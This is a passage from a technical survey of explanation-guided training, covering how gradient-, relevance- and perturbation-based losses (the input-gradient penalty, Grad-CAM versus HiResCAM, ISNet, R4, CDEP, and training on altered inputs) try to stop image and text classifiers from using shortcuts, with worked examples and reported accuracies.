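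That argument weakens when the shortcut predicts the training labels better than any legitimate feature does. Removing the model's reliance on the shortcut then raises the task loss, but hiding that reliance from the explanation does not. The fooling rates of over 80% for Grad-CAM therefore do not estimate how often corrective training fails, and the risk of failure is probably greatest where the shortcut is most useful.

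It also matters whether the network is already trained when the penalty is introduced. Heo, Joo and Moon began with fully trained networks and used very small learning rates, which kept the weights close to a solution that already relied on the original features. A network trained with the penalty from the beginning doesn't start near such a solution.

However, when they added random noise to the weights of a fooled ResNet50, the fooling success rate did not change radically. The misleading solutions therefore seem to fill a fairly broad region rather than a few isolated points, which would make them easier for an optimiser to reach.

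### The softmax shift

In one case, it is possible to show that ordinary training does find the empty solution. A classifier's last layer gives each class a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because exp(g(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator. But it changes each logit's input gradient by the gradient of g, which can be anything.

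Suppose a calibration patch t contributes at to the "benign" logit and bt to the "malignant" logit. Only the difference a − b affects the probabilities. Let a be 2 and b be 0, and penalise the gradient of the "benign" logit, a natural choice when every patched training image is benign. If the task favours a difference of 2, a simple version of the total loss is

(a − b − 2)² + λa²

For any positive λ, the loss has only one minimum, at a = 0 and b = −2, and gradient descent with a suitable step size will reach it. The penalty is then zero, but with everything else equal, a patch raises the probability of "benign" from 50% to 88%, as before.

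The same is possible in a deep network. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class shifts all the logits equally. The task loss stays exactly the same, so it does not discourage the change. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrated the effect by altering a VGG19 network. Heatmaps computed from logits became strongly distorted, while those computed from probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs could unintentionally produce two models that differ in this way.

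Penalising every logit closes this loophole. In the example, a² + b² cannot fall below 2 while the difference stays at 2. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) describes the same remedy in a practical method, ISNet, which trains a classifier with a penalty on LRP relevance in the image background. The original ISNet computes a heatmap for each class, because a background feature that lowers the other classes' logits may not appear in the winning class's map. Training time therefore grows with the number of classes.

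One of their faster versions explains only the log-odds of one class, ln(p / (1 − p)). With two classes, this is the difference between the logits, so shifting both logits equally doesn't change it.

Using the gradient of the probability also removes the effect of the shift, but the model can then lower the penalty by relying on the patch more. In the example, that gradient at t = 1 is (a − b) · p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when a − b is 2 and about 0.0005 when a − b is 10.

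Gradients of the task loss have a similar weakness, since they are close to zero for very confident predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a tiny, rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient greatly. For example, a sine wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. Unlike with the shift, they prove only that such functions exist.

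### Inaccurate scores that still work

An explainer can also be poor at explaining but adequate for training. Suppose it multiplies a feature's true effect by a positive number that varies arbitrarily from image to image. In one image, a patch has an effect of 3 and the multiplier is 0.1, so the score is 0.3. In another, the same patch has an effect of 1 and the multiplier is 10, so the score is 10. Someone comparing the scores would conclude that the patch mattered far more in the second image, when it actually mattered less.

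The score is still zero exactly when the patch has no effect. If a weight w controls that effect in every image and cᵢ is the multiplier for image i, the penalty is proportional to w² Σᵢ cᵢ², so its derivative always pushes w towards zero. The scores no longer satisfy completeness, which means adding up to the change in the model's output, but this penalty works without it.

The bad scaling is still a problem because it weights images unequally. With multipliers of 0.1 and 10, the second image has 10,000 times the weight of the first in the squared penalty. If the network uses the patch differently in the two images, training will correct the first very slowly. Training must also be unable to change the multiplier. The factor p(1 − p) in the probability gradient fails this requirement, because training can shrink it by making the model more confident.

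### Training on explainers with poor records

There is little direct evidence on how explainers that fail these tests perform in training. No published experiment appears to have used guided backpropagation in an explanation loss. Such a loss would be easy to write, because *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) already adapted the 2017 input-gradient penalty to accept any attribution method.

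Relevance propagation has a longer history as a training signal. *Improving a neural network model by explanation-guided training for glioma classification* (2021), for example, penalises a brain-scan classifier when its LRP map does not focus on the tumour. But LRP is a family of rules, and success with one does not show that another works. The original ISNet mainly uses the LRP-ε rule, which adds a small constant ε to its denominators. Without that constant, the rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input in common ReLU networks, and it does not have the convergence problem of z⁺. According to Bassi and colleagues, the constant reduces noise enough for training to converge in very deep networks, where training with gradient times input did not.

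Their Dual ISNet is the closest thing to a direct test, because it does train on z⁺ maps. It produces two maps per image, one with LRP-ε and one with z⁺, and each covers all the classes together. In the LRP-ε map, positive background relevance for one class can cancel negative relevance for another, which makes the background look less important than it is. The z⁺ map has no negative scores, so this cancellation can't happen, but the map omits evidence against a class. Penalising background relevance in both maps is meant to compensate for both problems. Because each map covers all the classes at once, the z⁺ map's inability to tell them apart may also matter less here than it would to someone reading an explanation.

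Bassi and colleagues report that their networks reduced shortcut learning and outperformed several leading models on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not contributed training images. A rule with a poor record can therefore be part of a successful loss, although this result does not show how much the z⁺ map contributed. Bassi and colleagues warn that optimising the map alone can be insufficient.

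Another approach is to skip the explanation loss for examples whose attributions look unreliable. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) applies this loss only when the model classifies an image correctly and confidently and the attribution map covers a small enough area. Other images contribute only the classification loss. These conditions filter out diffuse maps, but a compact map can still be wrong, and a confident, correct prediction can still rest on a shortcut.

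*Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) includes a rare comparison of different explainers in training. Vision transformers divide an image into tiles and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention. Chefer and colleagues used an explainer that combines attention values with gradients, and fine-tuned trained networks on just 1,500 images with masks around the main object. Their loss has a background term that pushes relevance outside the object towards zero, a weaker foreground term that pushes relevance inside it towards one, and a classification term that makes the model more confident in its current prediction.

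They compared this with fine-tuning on the 2017 input-gradient penalty. Neither test set below resembles the usual ImageNet photographs. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, and ObjectNet shows objects from varied viewpoints and against varied backgrounds. The figures are accuracies for two networks, ViT-B and DeiT-B:

| Fine-tuning | ViT-B, ImageNet-A | ViT-B, ObjectNet | DeiT-B, ImageNet-A | DeiT-B, ObjectNet |
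|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 35.1% | 12.9% | 31.4% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 18.9% | 38.1% | 14.8% | 33.6% |
| Full relevance-map loss | 24.1% | 42.2% | 17.2% | 35.9% |
| Without the background term | 19.1% | 39.7% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
| Without the foreground term | 24.1% | 41.8% | 17.9% | 35.8% |
| With true labels in the classification term | 21.5% | 40.3% | 17.2% | 35.6% |

The input gradient passed the 2018 randomization test, but it was the less effective training signal here. Chefer and colleagues say that input gradients are less stable in transformers, and they had to tune the input-gradient penalty separately for each network. Their loss has two other advantages, the foreground term and a classification term that boosts confidence. It still outperforms the input-gradient baseline without the foreground term, and also when its classification term uses the true labels, as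 the baseline's does. The explainer is therefore a plausible cause of the difference, although they report no result with both advantages removed at once.

Across all seven networks tested, the full loss raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and lowered it by 0.8 points on the ordinary ImageNet validation set. The classification term mattered for some networks. Without it, ViT-B's accuracy on that validation set fell from 81.5% to 77.8%, and it scored 17.9% on ImageNet-A and 37.6% on ObjectNet, slightly below its scores with the input-gradient penalty.

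Both these experiments and the fooling experiments started from fully trained networks and used similarly small learning rates. Here, accuracy on unfamiliar images rose, which would not have happened if fine-tuning had changed only the relevance maps. On DeiT-B, most of the gain disappeared without the background term, so a penalty on a trained network's explanations can change what the network does.

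## How do gradient-based explanation losses work, and can they be repaired?

Gradient-based losses compute their attributions from derivatives of the model. Most of them adapt the penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017, which for one training example is

λ · Σ_d ( m_d · ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k )²

Here x_d is input feature d, m_d is its value in the mask (1 if irrelevant), and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. The attribution is therefore the input gradient of the sum of the log-probabilities over all classes. The total loss also includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of all the network's weights.

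Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they worked best in practice. Summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using the predicted class alone, perhaps because the predicted class changes abruptly at the decision boundary.

In one test of the penalty, Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that a network could predict the label from either. An ordinary network reached 92% accuracy, but only 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test set. They report that a network trained with a penalty on those measurements had almost exactly the same accuracy with and without them.

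The penalty can also work without human masks. In a procedure called find-another-explanation, Ross and colleagues train a network, mask every feature whose gradient is at least about two-thirds of the largest one, and train a new network with that mask. On Decoy-MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy of ordinary MNIST. The procedure only supplies alternative models, so an expert still has to choose between them.

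### Differentiating twice

A training step differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. A gradient-based explanation loss already contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, so the step needs mixed second derivatives. Software computes their effect by running backpropagation twice, which is why Drucker and Le Cun called their 1992 method double backpropagation. The first pass runs from the output to the input and gives the input gradient. The second runs back through the calculations of the first and gives the effect of each weight on the penalty. The software never has to store the full table of second derivatives, which keeps the extra computation moderate. Heo and colleagues measured 2.3 times the running time of ordinary training on skin-lesion images.

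ReLUs limit what this process can change. A hidden unit v · ReLU(ux + b) has a slope of vu when it is active and zero otherwise. A penalty on that slope can change u and v, but the slope does not depend on b except at the point where the unit switches on, so the penalty gives almost no information about where that point should be.

### A blind spot at even odds

With two classes, let z be the difference between the logits and p the probability of the first class. The derivative of log p with respect to z is 1 − p, and the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p. The gradient that the 2017 penalty squares is therefore

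(1 − 2p) · ∂z/∂x_d

This is zero when p is 0.5, however strongly z depends on the masked feature. Other choices of output have different blind spots. The table gives the size of the factor that multiplies the logit gradient in each case:

| Output that the loss differentiates | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Log-probability of the predicted class | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
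| Sum of log-probabilities | 0 | 0.8 | 0.98 |

The summed version works well on confident predictions, where the probability and its logarithm give almost no signal. Its own signal is weak near even odds, which is usually less harmful because the task loss pushes predictions away from there. But networks often start training near even odds, so the penalty is weak at first. Training can also lower the penalty by making predictions less certain, moving p towards 0.5.

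With K classes and logits f_k, the gradient is Σ_k (1 − K·p_k) · ∂f_k/∂x_d. The bracketed factors sum to zero, so adding the same function to every logit has no effect on the gradient. This closes the softmax loophole, but effects on different classes can still cancel. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and a patch raises the second logit by as much as it lowers the third. The patch changes which of those two classes is more probable, yet the penalty is zero. A penalty on the logit difference for each pair of classes would detect this, but it would take more computation.

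### Other gradients, other layers

*GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) applied a similar penalty to medical images, using lesion outlines as masks. With two classes, it penalises the gradient of the difference between the class outputs everywhere outside the lesion. If those outputs are logits, the penalty still applies when the model gives both classes equal probability.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2021), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, extended integrated gradients by replacing the single baseline with examples drawn from the training data. For each example, their explainer, expected gradients, picks a random point on the line between the example and the input, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between the example and the input. Averaging many draws gives the attribution, but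 a training step can use one or a few, because the errors average out over many steps. Since expected gradients samples gradients between examples, it can detect a curve such as 3t² − 2t³, which is flat at both values found in the data.

Better coverage does not guarantee a better training signal. When Heo and colleagues penalised integrated gradients on their version of Decoy-MNIST, accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 72.5% when they penalised ordinary input gradients. They give no reason for the difference.

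Other losses act on a later layer. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations* (Schramowski et al., 2020), a study of diseased plants, replaced the input gradient with Grad-CAM. This makes the attribution less noisy and shortens the backward pass, but Grad-CAM has its own flaw.

### When Grad-CAM highlights the wrong place

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that Grad-CAM can highlight places that contributed nothing to the score because it averages gradients over positions. The paper's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies the gradient by the activation at each position, then sums the products across channels.

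Suppose the last convolutional layer has one channel, with an activation of 4 at a calibration patch and 2 at the lesion. The final layer multiplies these by 0 and 3, so the score of 6 comes entirely from the lesion. HiResCAM gives 0 for the patch and 6 for the lesion. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 1.5, which gives 6 for the patch and 3 for the lesion.

A penalty on this Grad-CAM map would apply even though the model already doesn't use the patch. The score at the patch depends on the sum of the two weights, so the penalty pushes both down equally. If it changed only the weights, it would move them from 0 and 3 to −1.5 and 1.5. The model would then use the lesion half as much and start using the patch. Training might instead lower the activation at the patch, which would be harmless, but the penalty doesn't favour that solution.

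Grad-CAM can also make the opposite error and miss a patch that affects the score. If the weights are 3 for the patch and −3 for the lesion, they average to zero, so the map is blank and the penalty is zero, even though the patch adds 12 to the score.

HiResCAM avoids both errors when a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, because its values then add up to the class score, apart from a constant. In such a network the gradients are the final layer's weights, so a loss based on HiResCAM needs no extra backward pass. Draelos and Carin do not guarantee that HiResCAM avoids the errors in networks that end in several fully connected layers, or for maps from earlier layers.

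In many common networks, including standard ResNets and DenseNets, the two methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer. These networks average each channel over all positions before the final layer, so every position in a channel has the same weight and Grad-CAM's averaging doesn't change the map. Whether a Grad-CAM penalty has this flaw therefore depends on the architecture.

Even a correct map at this layer describes positions in a coarse grid, not pixels. Each activation depends on a wide area of the image, so information about a patch can reach the grid cell that contains the lesion, where a penalty on the patch's own cell would miss it.

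The flaw is hard to see by eye. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, and for most kinds of object the workers judged the Grad-CAM map more focused on the object. Grad-CAM was often more plausible, although HiResCAM was more faithful. A loss that rewards overlap with human masks could easily favor the less faithful map too.

### Choosing a loss and a depth

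The formula that measures the attribution against the mask also matters. Sukrut Rao and colleagues tested several such formulas in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023). They trained classifiers on VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, using boxes drawn around objects as masks. They also varied the explainer, the type of network and the depth at which the loss acts, from the input to the last layer.

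One of their losses is the sum of absolute differences between the attribution and the box. It rewards a map that fills the box evenly, including any background inside it. Their preferred alternative, the Energy loss, rewards a high value of

(positive attribution inside the box) / (all positive attribution)

The Energy loss does not require the attribution to fill the box, and the resulting models focused more on the objects themselves. It gave the best balance between classification performance and the share of attribution inside the box, while the absolute-difference loss made the attribution map match the box's shape more closely. The Energy loss also worked with boxes on as few as 1% of the training images and with boxes that were too large. Localisation improved both at the input and at the last layer, where attributions take less computation.

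Because the Energy loss is a ratio, training cannot lower it by shrinking the whole attribution map, as it can with the squared penalty. But training can still lower it without reducing the model's use of the background. If the attribution is 1 inside the box and 1 outside, the share inside is 0.5. Raising the inside value to 9 increases that share to 0.9, which lowers the loss but leaves the background's contribution unchanged. The background then matters less relative to the object, but it may still change a prediction when the object is hard to recognise.

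### The gaps between training points

All of these losses share a more basic limitation when they use ordinary gradients. As with the curve 3t² − 2t³, they control the slope only at the training points. A ReLU network can easily contain a similar curve, again with a shortcut t that is 0 or 1 in the data:

f(t) = w · ReLU(t − 0.25) − w · ReLU(t − 0.75)

The function is flat until t = 0.25, rises with slope w until t = 0.75, and is then flat again. Switching t from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.5w, but the penalty does not act on w and cannot move the sloped section to the points where the penalty measures the gradient.

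Heo and colleagues analyse this problem with a Gaussian process, a model that defines a probability distribution over functions. How smooth those functions are depends on a length scale for each input. With a long length scale, the function changes slowly as that input changes. Their Theorem 1 considers two inputs, of which the second is the shortcut, and adds the requirement that the fitted function have zero gradient with respect to the shortcut at every training point. The theorem concerns how much the function still changes when the shortcut changes by δ:

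f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

The symbol Θ hides constant factors. The ratio α/β is the average inverse squared length scale under the distribution that Heo and colleagues assume. The bound shrinks only when α/β does, which requires a very smooth function.

Suppose the Gaussian process has a prior mean of zero and a single training point, at t = 0, where the function must equal 1 and have zero slope. It predicts exp(−t²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. At t = 1, the prediction is 0.14 for a length scale of 0.5, 0.61 for 1 and 0.995 for 10. All three functions satisfy the gradient requirement, but only the one with length scale 10 is nearly independent of t.

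The theorem is better read as an explanation of this mechanism than as a strict lower bound. If every training label is zero, the fitted function is zero everywhere and does not change, so the hidden constants must depend on the labels. The proof also averages over length scales but treats some coefficients that depend on them as fixed.

In a Gaussian process, one could smooth the response to the shortcut alone by giving that feature a long length scale. Deep networks have no such per-feature setting, so researchers usually rely on weight decay, which smooths the response to every feature. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and zero masked gradients at the training points, Heo and colleagues derive an upper limit on the change in output that grows with the squares of the weights. Small weights therefore limit how sharply the network can respond to the shortcut, but also to the features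 it should use.

Heo and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional problem where the network was supposed to ignore the vertical coordinate. With the gradient penalty and no weight decay, the decision boundary was nearly vertical beside each training point but curved between the points. Adding strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

The same trade-off appears on images. On Heo's Decoy-MNIST, the median size of the masked gradient under the penalty was only 0.0023, but this was still about a quarter of the gradient on the digit. The penalty had apparently flattened the network's response to both the masked region and the digit. On skin lesions, the penalty raised accuracy on benign images without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on malignant images fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Accuracy on malignant images varied widely between runs.

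Ghitu and colleagues found more direct evidence that weight decay matters. On Decoy-MNIST, they varied the weight decay and the share of training images with masks. For the plain gradient penalty and other earlier methods, worst-group accuracy depended strongly on the weight decay and hardly at all on the share of masks. They suspect that weight decay produced most of the improvement in many earlier papers, or was at least necessary for it. Their uncorrected network had no weight decay, so part of the gradient penalty's advantage over it may come from smoothing alone.

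A stronger gradient penalty doesn't solve the problem. In Ross's two-dimensional example, a penalty that far outweighed the task loss led training to areas near the edge of the data where it could set the gradients to zero. Penalising second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes, avoided this. Computing them exactly multiplies the computation by the number of inputs, which exceeds 150,000 for ImageNet photographs. A faster estimate compares the gradient at an input with the gradient at a slightly altered copy.

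### Controlling the gradient over a region

Ghitu and colleagues propose a repair called R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons". It replaces the gradient at the training point with the largest masked gradient in a region around it:

λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here ξ is a change to the input, ε is its maximum size, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The mask appears twice so that only irrelevant features change and only their gradients count.

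In the ramp example, a region of radius 1 around t = 0 includes the slope and gives a penalty of λw. A region of radius 0.1 doesn't reach the slope, so the penalty is still zero. The region therefore needs to cover the values that the shortcut can take when the model is used. It can be large because the changes affect only features that should not matter.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so R4 has three approximate versions.

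The random version tries several random changes to the masked features and keeps the worst result. It is simple and easy to run in parallel, but it can miss a narrow ramp. If the ramp covers 1% of the region, ten random samples have only about a 10% chance of landing on it.

The adversarial version searches for the worst change by repeatedly stepping in the direction that alters the gradient most. This usually needs fewer guesses, but it can stop at a change that is not the worst. ReLUs make the search harder because a logit's gradient stays constant until a ReLU switches on or off, so the search has no direction to follow. A softmax after the logits adds some curvature.

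The certified version calculates an upper limit that holds everywhere in the region. It uses a technique that Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) developed in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* to prevent attackers from manipulating explanations. The method passes lower and upper limits for each input through the network, giving a range for every activation. It then passes ranges back through the gradient calculation. A ReLU whose input is always positive has a slope of 1, one whose input is always negative has a slope of 0, and any other is given the range 0 to 1.

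If t lies between 0 and 1 in the ramp example, each ReLU might be on or off. Each slope is therefore between 0 and 1, and the method calculates a range of −w to w for the gradient. This range includes the true slope of w, which the ordinary penalty misses. Because the method doesn't track that one ReLU always switches on before the other, the range also includes −w, which never occurs. Such overestimates tend to accumulate from layer to layer, so the method is less useful for large networks.

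Wicker and colleagues penalized the width of the gradient's range during training. On MNIST, they could certify that no input would move a fully connected network's attribution into a corner of the image. This protection reduced accuracy by about two percentage points for every 0.01 added to the training radius. On skin images, accuracy fell by 5%. They also certified attributions against changes of up to 2.5% in each weight, which protects against the fine-tuning attacks on explanations only when the changes stay within that limit.

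### How well R4 works

Ghitu and colleagues compared R4 with the plain penalty and with a version that uses SmoothGrad. Their text task uses film reviews. They added "spielberg" to the start of every positive training review and "jonah" to every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random into each test review. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | ISIC | Film reviews |
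|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 22.4% | 51.7% | 0.1% |
| Plain gradient penalty | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| Smoothed gradient | 85.3% | 64.6% | 68.6% |
| Random R4 | 88.9% | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Adversarial R4 | 89.5% | 66.7% | 83.0% |
| Certified R4 | 94.7% | 71.5% | Not tested |

Smoothing the gradient made almost no difference on Decoy-MNIST, although SmoothGrad protects explanations against manipulation. SmoothGrad averages slopes, so those in opposite directions can cancel, and a steep slope in a small area has little influence. R4 instead penalises the worst case and changes only the masked features.

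The most thorough search did not always have the highest average score. On ISIC, the random version did, but the certified version's results varied by about 9 points between runs, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The text results varied even more, with a standard deviation of about 20 points for the plain penalty and 12 for adversarial R4. On photographs of plant leaves, certified R4 raised worst-group accuracy from the plain penalty's 64.8% to 82.3%, while random R4 barely improved it.

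Certified R4 also avoids some of the side effects of smoothing. On Decoy-MNIST, the average width of the certified gradient range was 0.93 for masked features and 39.4 for the others. With the plain penalty, the widths were 4.35 and 7.7. Certified R4 therefore restricted the network's response to the decoy while leaving it free to respond to the digit in complex ways. It needed no weight decay on this dataset, and it kept its accuracy as the share of images with masks fell, until no masks remained.

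This version was more sensitive to the choice of network. Its accuracy fell rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, although the masked gradient still hardly varied. They think the guarantee may be too strict for some networks and suggest relaxing it during training. They did not run this version on their largest models, ResNet-18 and BERT.

### From a small gradient to a small change

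The purpose of controlling a region is to limit how much the output changes when the masked features change. Ghitu and colleagues state that if the masked gradient is never larger than δ within the region, then

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δε(1 + ε/2)

Their proof relies on the false assumption that a limit on the gradient also limits the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For example, the slope of 0.01 · sin(100t) never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 100.

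The conclusion is still true, and a simpler argument gives a stronger result. Let v be the change to the masked features. The total change in the output is the sum of the slopes along the straight line from x to x + v:

f(x + v) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x + sv) · v ds

Since v is nonzero only in its masked parts, only the masked gradient contributes to the change in output. If that gradient's norm never exceeds δ along this line, the output changes by at most δ‖v‖ ≤ δε. This follows from the mean value theorem and needs no second derivatives. The bound also holds for ReLU networks, because their kinks do not affect the integral of the gradient along the line.

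This limit grows with the size of the mask. The certified version lets each masked pixel vary by up to ε, so with n masked pixels the total distance can reach ε√n. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, the output can change by at most 0.02 for a 16-pixel decoy and 0.1 for a 400-pixel background.

### Size or change?

A more serious problem is that the formulas for the image versions of R4 don't match its stated objective. The objective penalises the size of the masked gradient. All three formulas instead penalise how far the gradient moves from its value at the training point:

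‖ ∇f(x) − ∇f(x′) ‖

As written, they also omit the mask on the gradient, so they apply to the relevant features too. The text versions do penalise the gradient's size.

This penalty misses a simple linear shortcut. If f(t) = 5t, the gradient is constant at 5, so the penalty is zero, yet changing t from 0 to 1 raises the output by 5. Ghitu and colleagues write that a small certified value means that neither the prediction nor its gradient responds to the masked features, but this is true only of the gradient. Wicker and colleagues state that their version of the penalty encourages a network to be locally linear, which is what they wanted for stable explanations, but local linearity is not enough to remove a shortcut.

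The gap may be smaller in practice if the penalty uses the gradient of the task loss, as in Wicker's method, rather than the gradient of a logit. Suppose the logit difference is 5t in favour of the correct class. The gradient of the loss is then about −2.5 at t = 0 and −0.03 at t = 1, because the model becomes much more confident. The penalty detects that change. This could help explain the good results on images, where test accuracy shows that the networks came to rely less on the decoys. But this effect depends on how confident the model is, so it doesn't restore the guarantee.

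Combining the two penalties limits how much the output can change within the region. If the masked gradient has size s at the training point and moves by at most c within the region, its size anywhere in the region is at most s + c. The output can then change by at most (s + c)ε, where ε is the region's radius. For example, if s is 0.02, c is 0.03 and the radius is 2, the limit is 0.1. The plain 2017 penalty reduces s if it acts on the same output f, and the change penalty reduces c. Penalising the gradient's size over the whole region, as the original R4 objective does, limits the output change with a single term.

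Only the certified version can guarantee this, because a random or adversarial search may underestimate c. Even then, the limit applies only to the training images, the features in their masks and changes within the radius. For a new photograph, someone would have to mark the irrelevant region and run the interval calculation again.

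## Are perturbation-based losses better?

Perturbation-based losses penalise a model when altering or removing masked features changes its output. They don't depend on the slope at a training point, so they can penalise shortcuts that an ordinary gradient penalty misses. For example, on the ramp that rises by 0.5w between t = 0 and t = 1, the gradient penalty is zero, but the squared change in output is 0.25w², and minimising it pushes w towards zero.

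There are two kinds of perturbation-based loss. Some methods use perturbations to compute an attribution and then penalise the scores of the masked features, so they still depend on an explainer. Others train the model to give the right answer when the masked features change. These methods need no explainer, so they do not require a faithful explanation, but their success depends on which changes the model sees in training.

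### Penalising the effect of a removal

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, trained models with several perturbation-based attributions. Their task was visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image. The models receive the image as a set of boxes around detected objects, each described by a list of numbers. The simplest attribution is leave-one-out:

Eⱼ = f(x) − f(x with box j replaced)

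Keep-one-in does the reverse and replaces every box except j. SHAP replaces many random subsets of boxes and fits a linear model to the results. Its scores are

E = (SᵀWS)⁻¹ SᵀWY

Each row of S records which boxes stayed in place, W holds the weight of each row, and Y holds the change in output relative to an image with every box replaced. The network's own weights affect only Y, so a training step needs no second derivatives.

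Perturbation-based losses take more computation because they need extra passes through the network. A full leave-one-out attribution takes one extra pass per feature, which is manageable for 15 boxes but not for 150,000 pixel values. Ying and colleagues reduce the computation by scoring only a few boxes per image in each step, since training covers many boxes over time. They also hold f(x) fixed when they differentiate the penalty, so the penalty changes the output on the altered image and leaves the output on the full image to the task loss.

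Leave-one-out can miss the influence of features that duplicate each other. Suppose a patch covers two boxes and the model's output is max(t₁, t₂), with both values equal to 1. Replacing either box alone leaves the output at 1, so both scores are zero, although replacing both would lower the output to 0. Pixels duplicate each other much more than boxes do, so a penalty on image data works better if it changes the whole masked region at once.

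### Contextual decomposition

Rieger and colleagues' contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP) also scores a group of features, but without altering the input. Its explainer splits each logit into β, the contribution of the group, and γ, the contribution of everything else. It carries both parts through the network, and at each layer they add up to the real activations. CDEP then penalises the difference between the group's score and a target, such as zero importance for a calibration patch.

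CDEP's split between the patch's contribution and everything else's depends on a convention wherever the network is nonlinear. Suppose the patch contributes 2 to a hidden unit and everything else contributes −3. A ReLU then outputs 0 with or without the patch, but a rule that credits the patch with ReLU(2) gives it a score of 2 and gives the rest −2. The score can differ from the effect of removing the patch, which is why CDEP is related to the perturbation-based methods but isn't one of them.

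CDEP computes its scores on the forward pass, so it avoids second derivatives and needs little extra memory. It can also fine-tune the last layers of a network while the early ones stay frozen, and it can penalise features that no mask could isolate. In ColorMNIST, each digit class has its own colour in training, and the test images have inverted colours. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so Rieger and colleagues penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%. The gradient penalty left it at 0.2%, and expected gradients raised it only to 10%, the same as guessing.

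On skin lesions, they found that the gradient penalty made the network worse. The area under the ROC curve (a measure of how well a model ranks malignant images above benign ones) was 0.87 for the uncorrected network on images without patches, 0.89 with CDEP and 0.75 with the gradient penalty. But because of memory limits, they had to train the gradient version with small batches and a low learning rate, and could not search more widely for good settings. Friedrich and colleagues found almost no difference on such images, with accuracies of 87.9% for CDEP and 88.1% for the gradient penalty. On a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, the gradient penalty did much better, with 89.4% accuracy against 76.7% for CDEP.

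CDEP did even worse in experiments by Heo and colleagues, but they give reasons to be cautious about that result. They trained a small network from scratch to keep the comparison fair, whereas CDEP's original skin-cancer results came from a large pretrained network and used different measures. The decoy also takes up far more of the image in their version of Decoy-MNIST. CDEP's low scores there show only that it can fail in this setting.

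### Training on altered inputs

Heo and colleagues do without an explainer. For each training example they minimise

L( f(x), y ) + λ · max over |ξ_d| ≤ κ of L( f(x + m ⊙ ξ), y )

L is the task loss, and κ is the largest change allowed in any one feature. As in R4, the mask m confines the change ξ to irrelevant features. The second term is large if some permitted change to those features makes the model give a wrong or low-confidence answer. No one can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so they tried three approximations.

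Avg-Ex replaces the maximum with an average. It adds random Gaussian noise to the masked features several times and averages the losses. This is the easiest version to run, but random noise may rarely produce harmful changes.

PGD-Ex uses projected gradient descent, a standard way of attacking image classifiers, to search for the change to the masked pixels that raises the loss most. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then trims any change that exceeds κ. Taking more than seven steps brought little benefit. Like the adversarial version of R4, the search can miss the worst change.

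IBP-Ex uses interval bound propagation, as certified R4 does, but applies it to the output instead of the gradient. It lets each masked pixel vary by up to κ and calculates a range for every logit. The loss then combines the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for the others. In the ramp example, if t can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.75 and the second between 0 and 0.25, so the calculated range for the output is −0.25w to 0.75w. This contains the true range, 0 to 0.5w, but is too wide. As with certified R4, such overestimates make the method best suited to small networks.

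On skin lesions, PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training and IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long, about the same as the gradient penalty. A method that avoids second derivatives can still be slow if it has to search for the worst change at every step.

### What coverage guarantees

According to Theorem 1, a gradient penalty works away from the training points only if the model is very smooth. Heo and colleagues offer Theorem 2, which concerns the same two-input Gaussian process, as the counterpart for training on altered inputs.

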